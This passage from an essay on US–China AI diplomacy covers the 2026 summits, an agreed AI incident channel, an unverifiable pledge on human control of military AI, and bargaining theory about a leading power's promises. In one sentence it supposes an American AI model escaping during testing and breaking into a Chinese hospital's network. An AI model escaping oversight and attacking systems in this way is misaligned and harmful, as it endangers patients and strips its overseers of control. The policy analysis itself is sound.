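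### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Bargaining is much less dangerous, and the United States and China began bargaining in 2026. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the two presidents agreed that their governments would discuss AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Officials first did so in September, as part of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

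Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, with the next meeting in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, said the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

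The published statements left out most of what an incident channel needs to work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said who will staff the channel, what counts as an incident, or what to do after a warning. Suppose an American model escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network. Without an agreed procedure, the United States might spend hours deciding whether to report the breach while China treated it as an attack. Bessent also expected the talks to cover checks on advanced models before release, but China's public summary did not mention these checks.

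Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Trump did mention "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026)). The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions on its own.

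Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Even if they did, compliance would be hard to check, because a drone that waits for an officer's approval looks the same from outside as one that does not, and a software update could turn the first into the second overnight.

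Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), "What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?", proposed on 24 November that the separate AI dialogue turn to what developers must do before they release a system. The dialogue was scheduled for that month but had not yet taken place.

A state risks so little by talking that it would do so whether it feared ruin or only lost sales. A concession that required a significant sacrifice would be better evidence of which it feared, but neither side made one over AI. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent insisted afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

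### Promises from a future dominant power

In a better bargain, the leader would promise to treat the laggard well after winning, so that the laggard could stop racing or drop its plans for sabotage. The leader may make this promise sincerely, but the laggard's ability to punish a broken promise is greatest on the day of signing and shrinks as the leader pulls ahead. Fearon argued in a 1995 article that this problem can cause wars even when both sides would prefer a deal. A declining state may attack now because a rising one cannot commit to restraint later.

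Such promises can be worth little. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea 20 years later.

The leader can make an offer more believable by handing over part of it at once. In the earlier settlement example, the laggard needed 22.2 points and saw only a one-in-three chance that the leader would honour its offer of 60. If the leader delivered 5 of those 60 points immediately, the offer would be worth 23.3, and the laggard should accept. The leader could deliver them as model weights that the laggard can keep running, or as chips installed on the laggard's territory. But a laggard with more chips could break the deal and resume racing, so the leader needs some assurance too.

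A trailing state that supplies something the leader needs has some protection, but it may not last. In 2025, China responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products require. In September 2026, the White House was still trying to get shipments back to an appropriate level. A leader with far better AI might find substitutes for the metals, and China would then lose its leverage around the time it needed it most.
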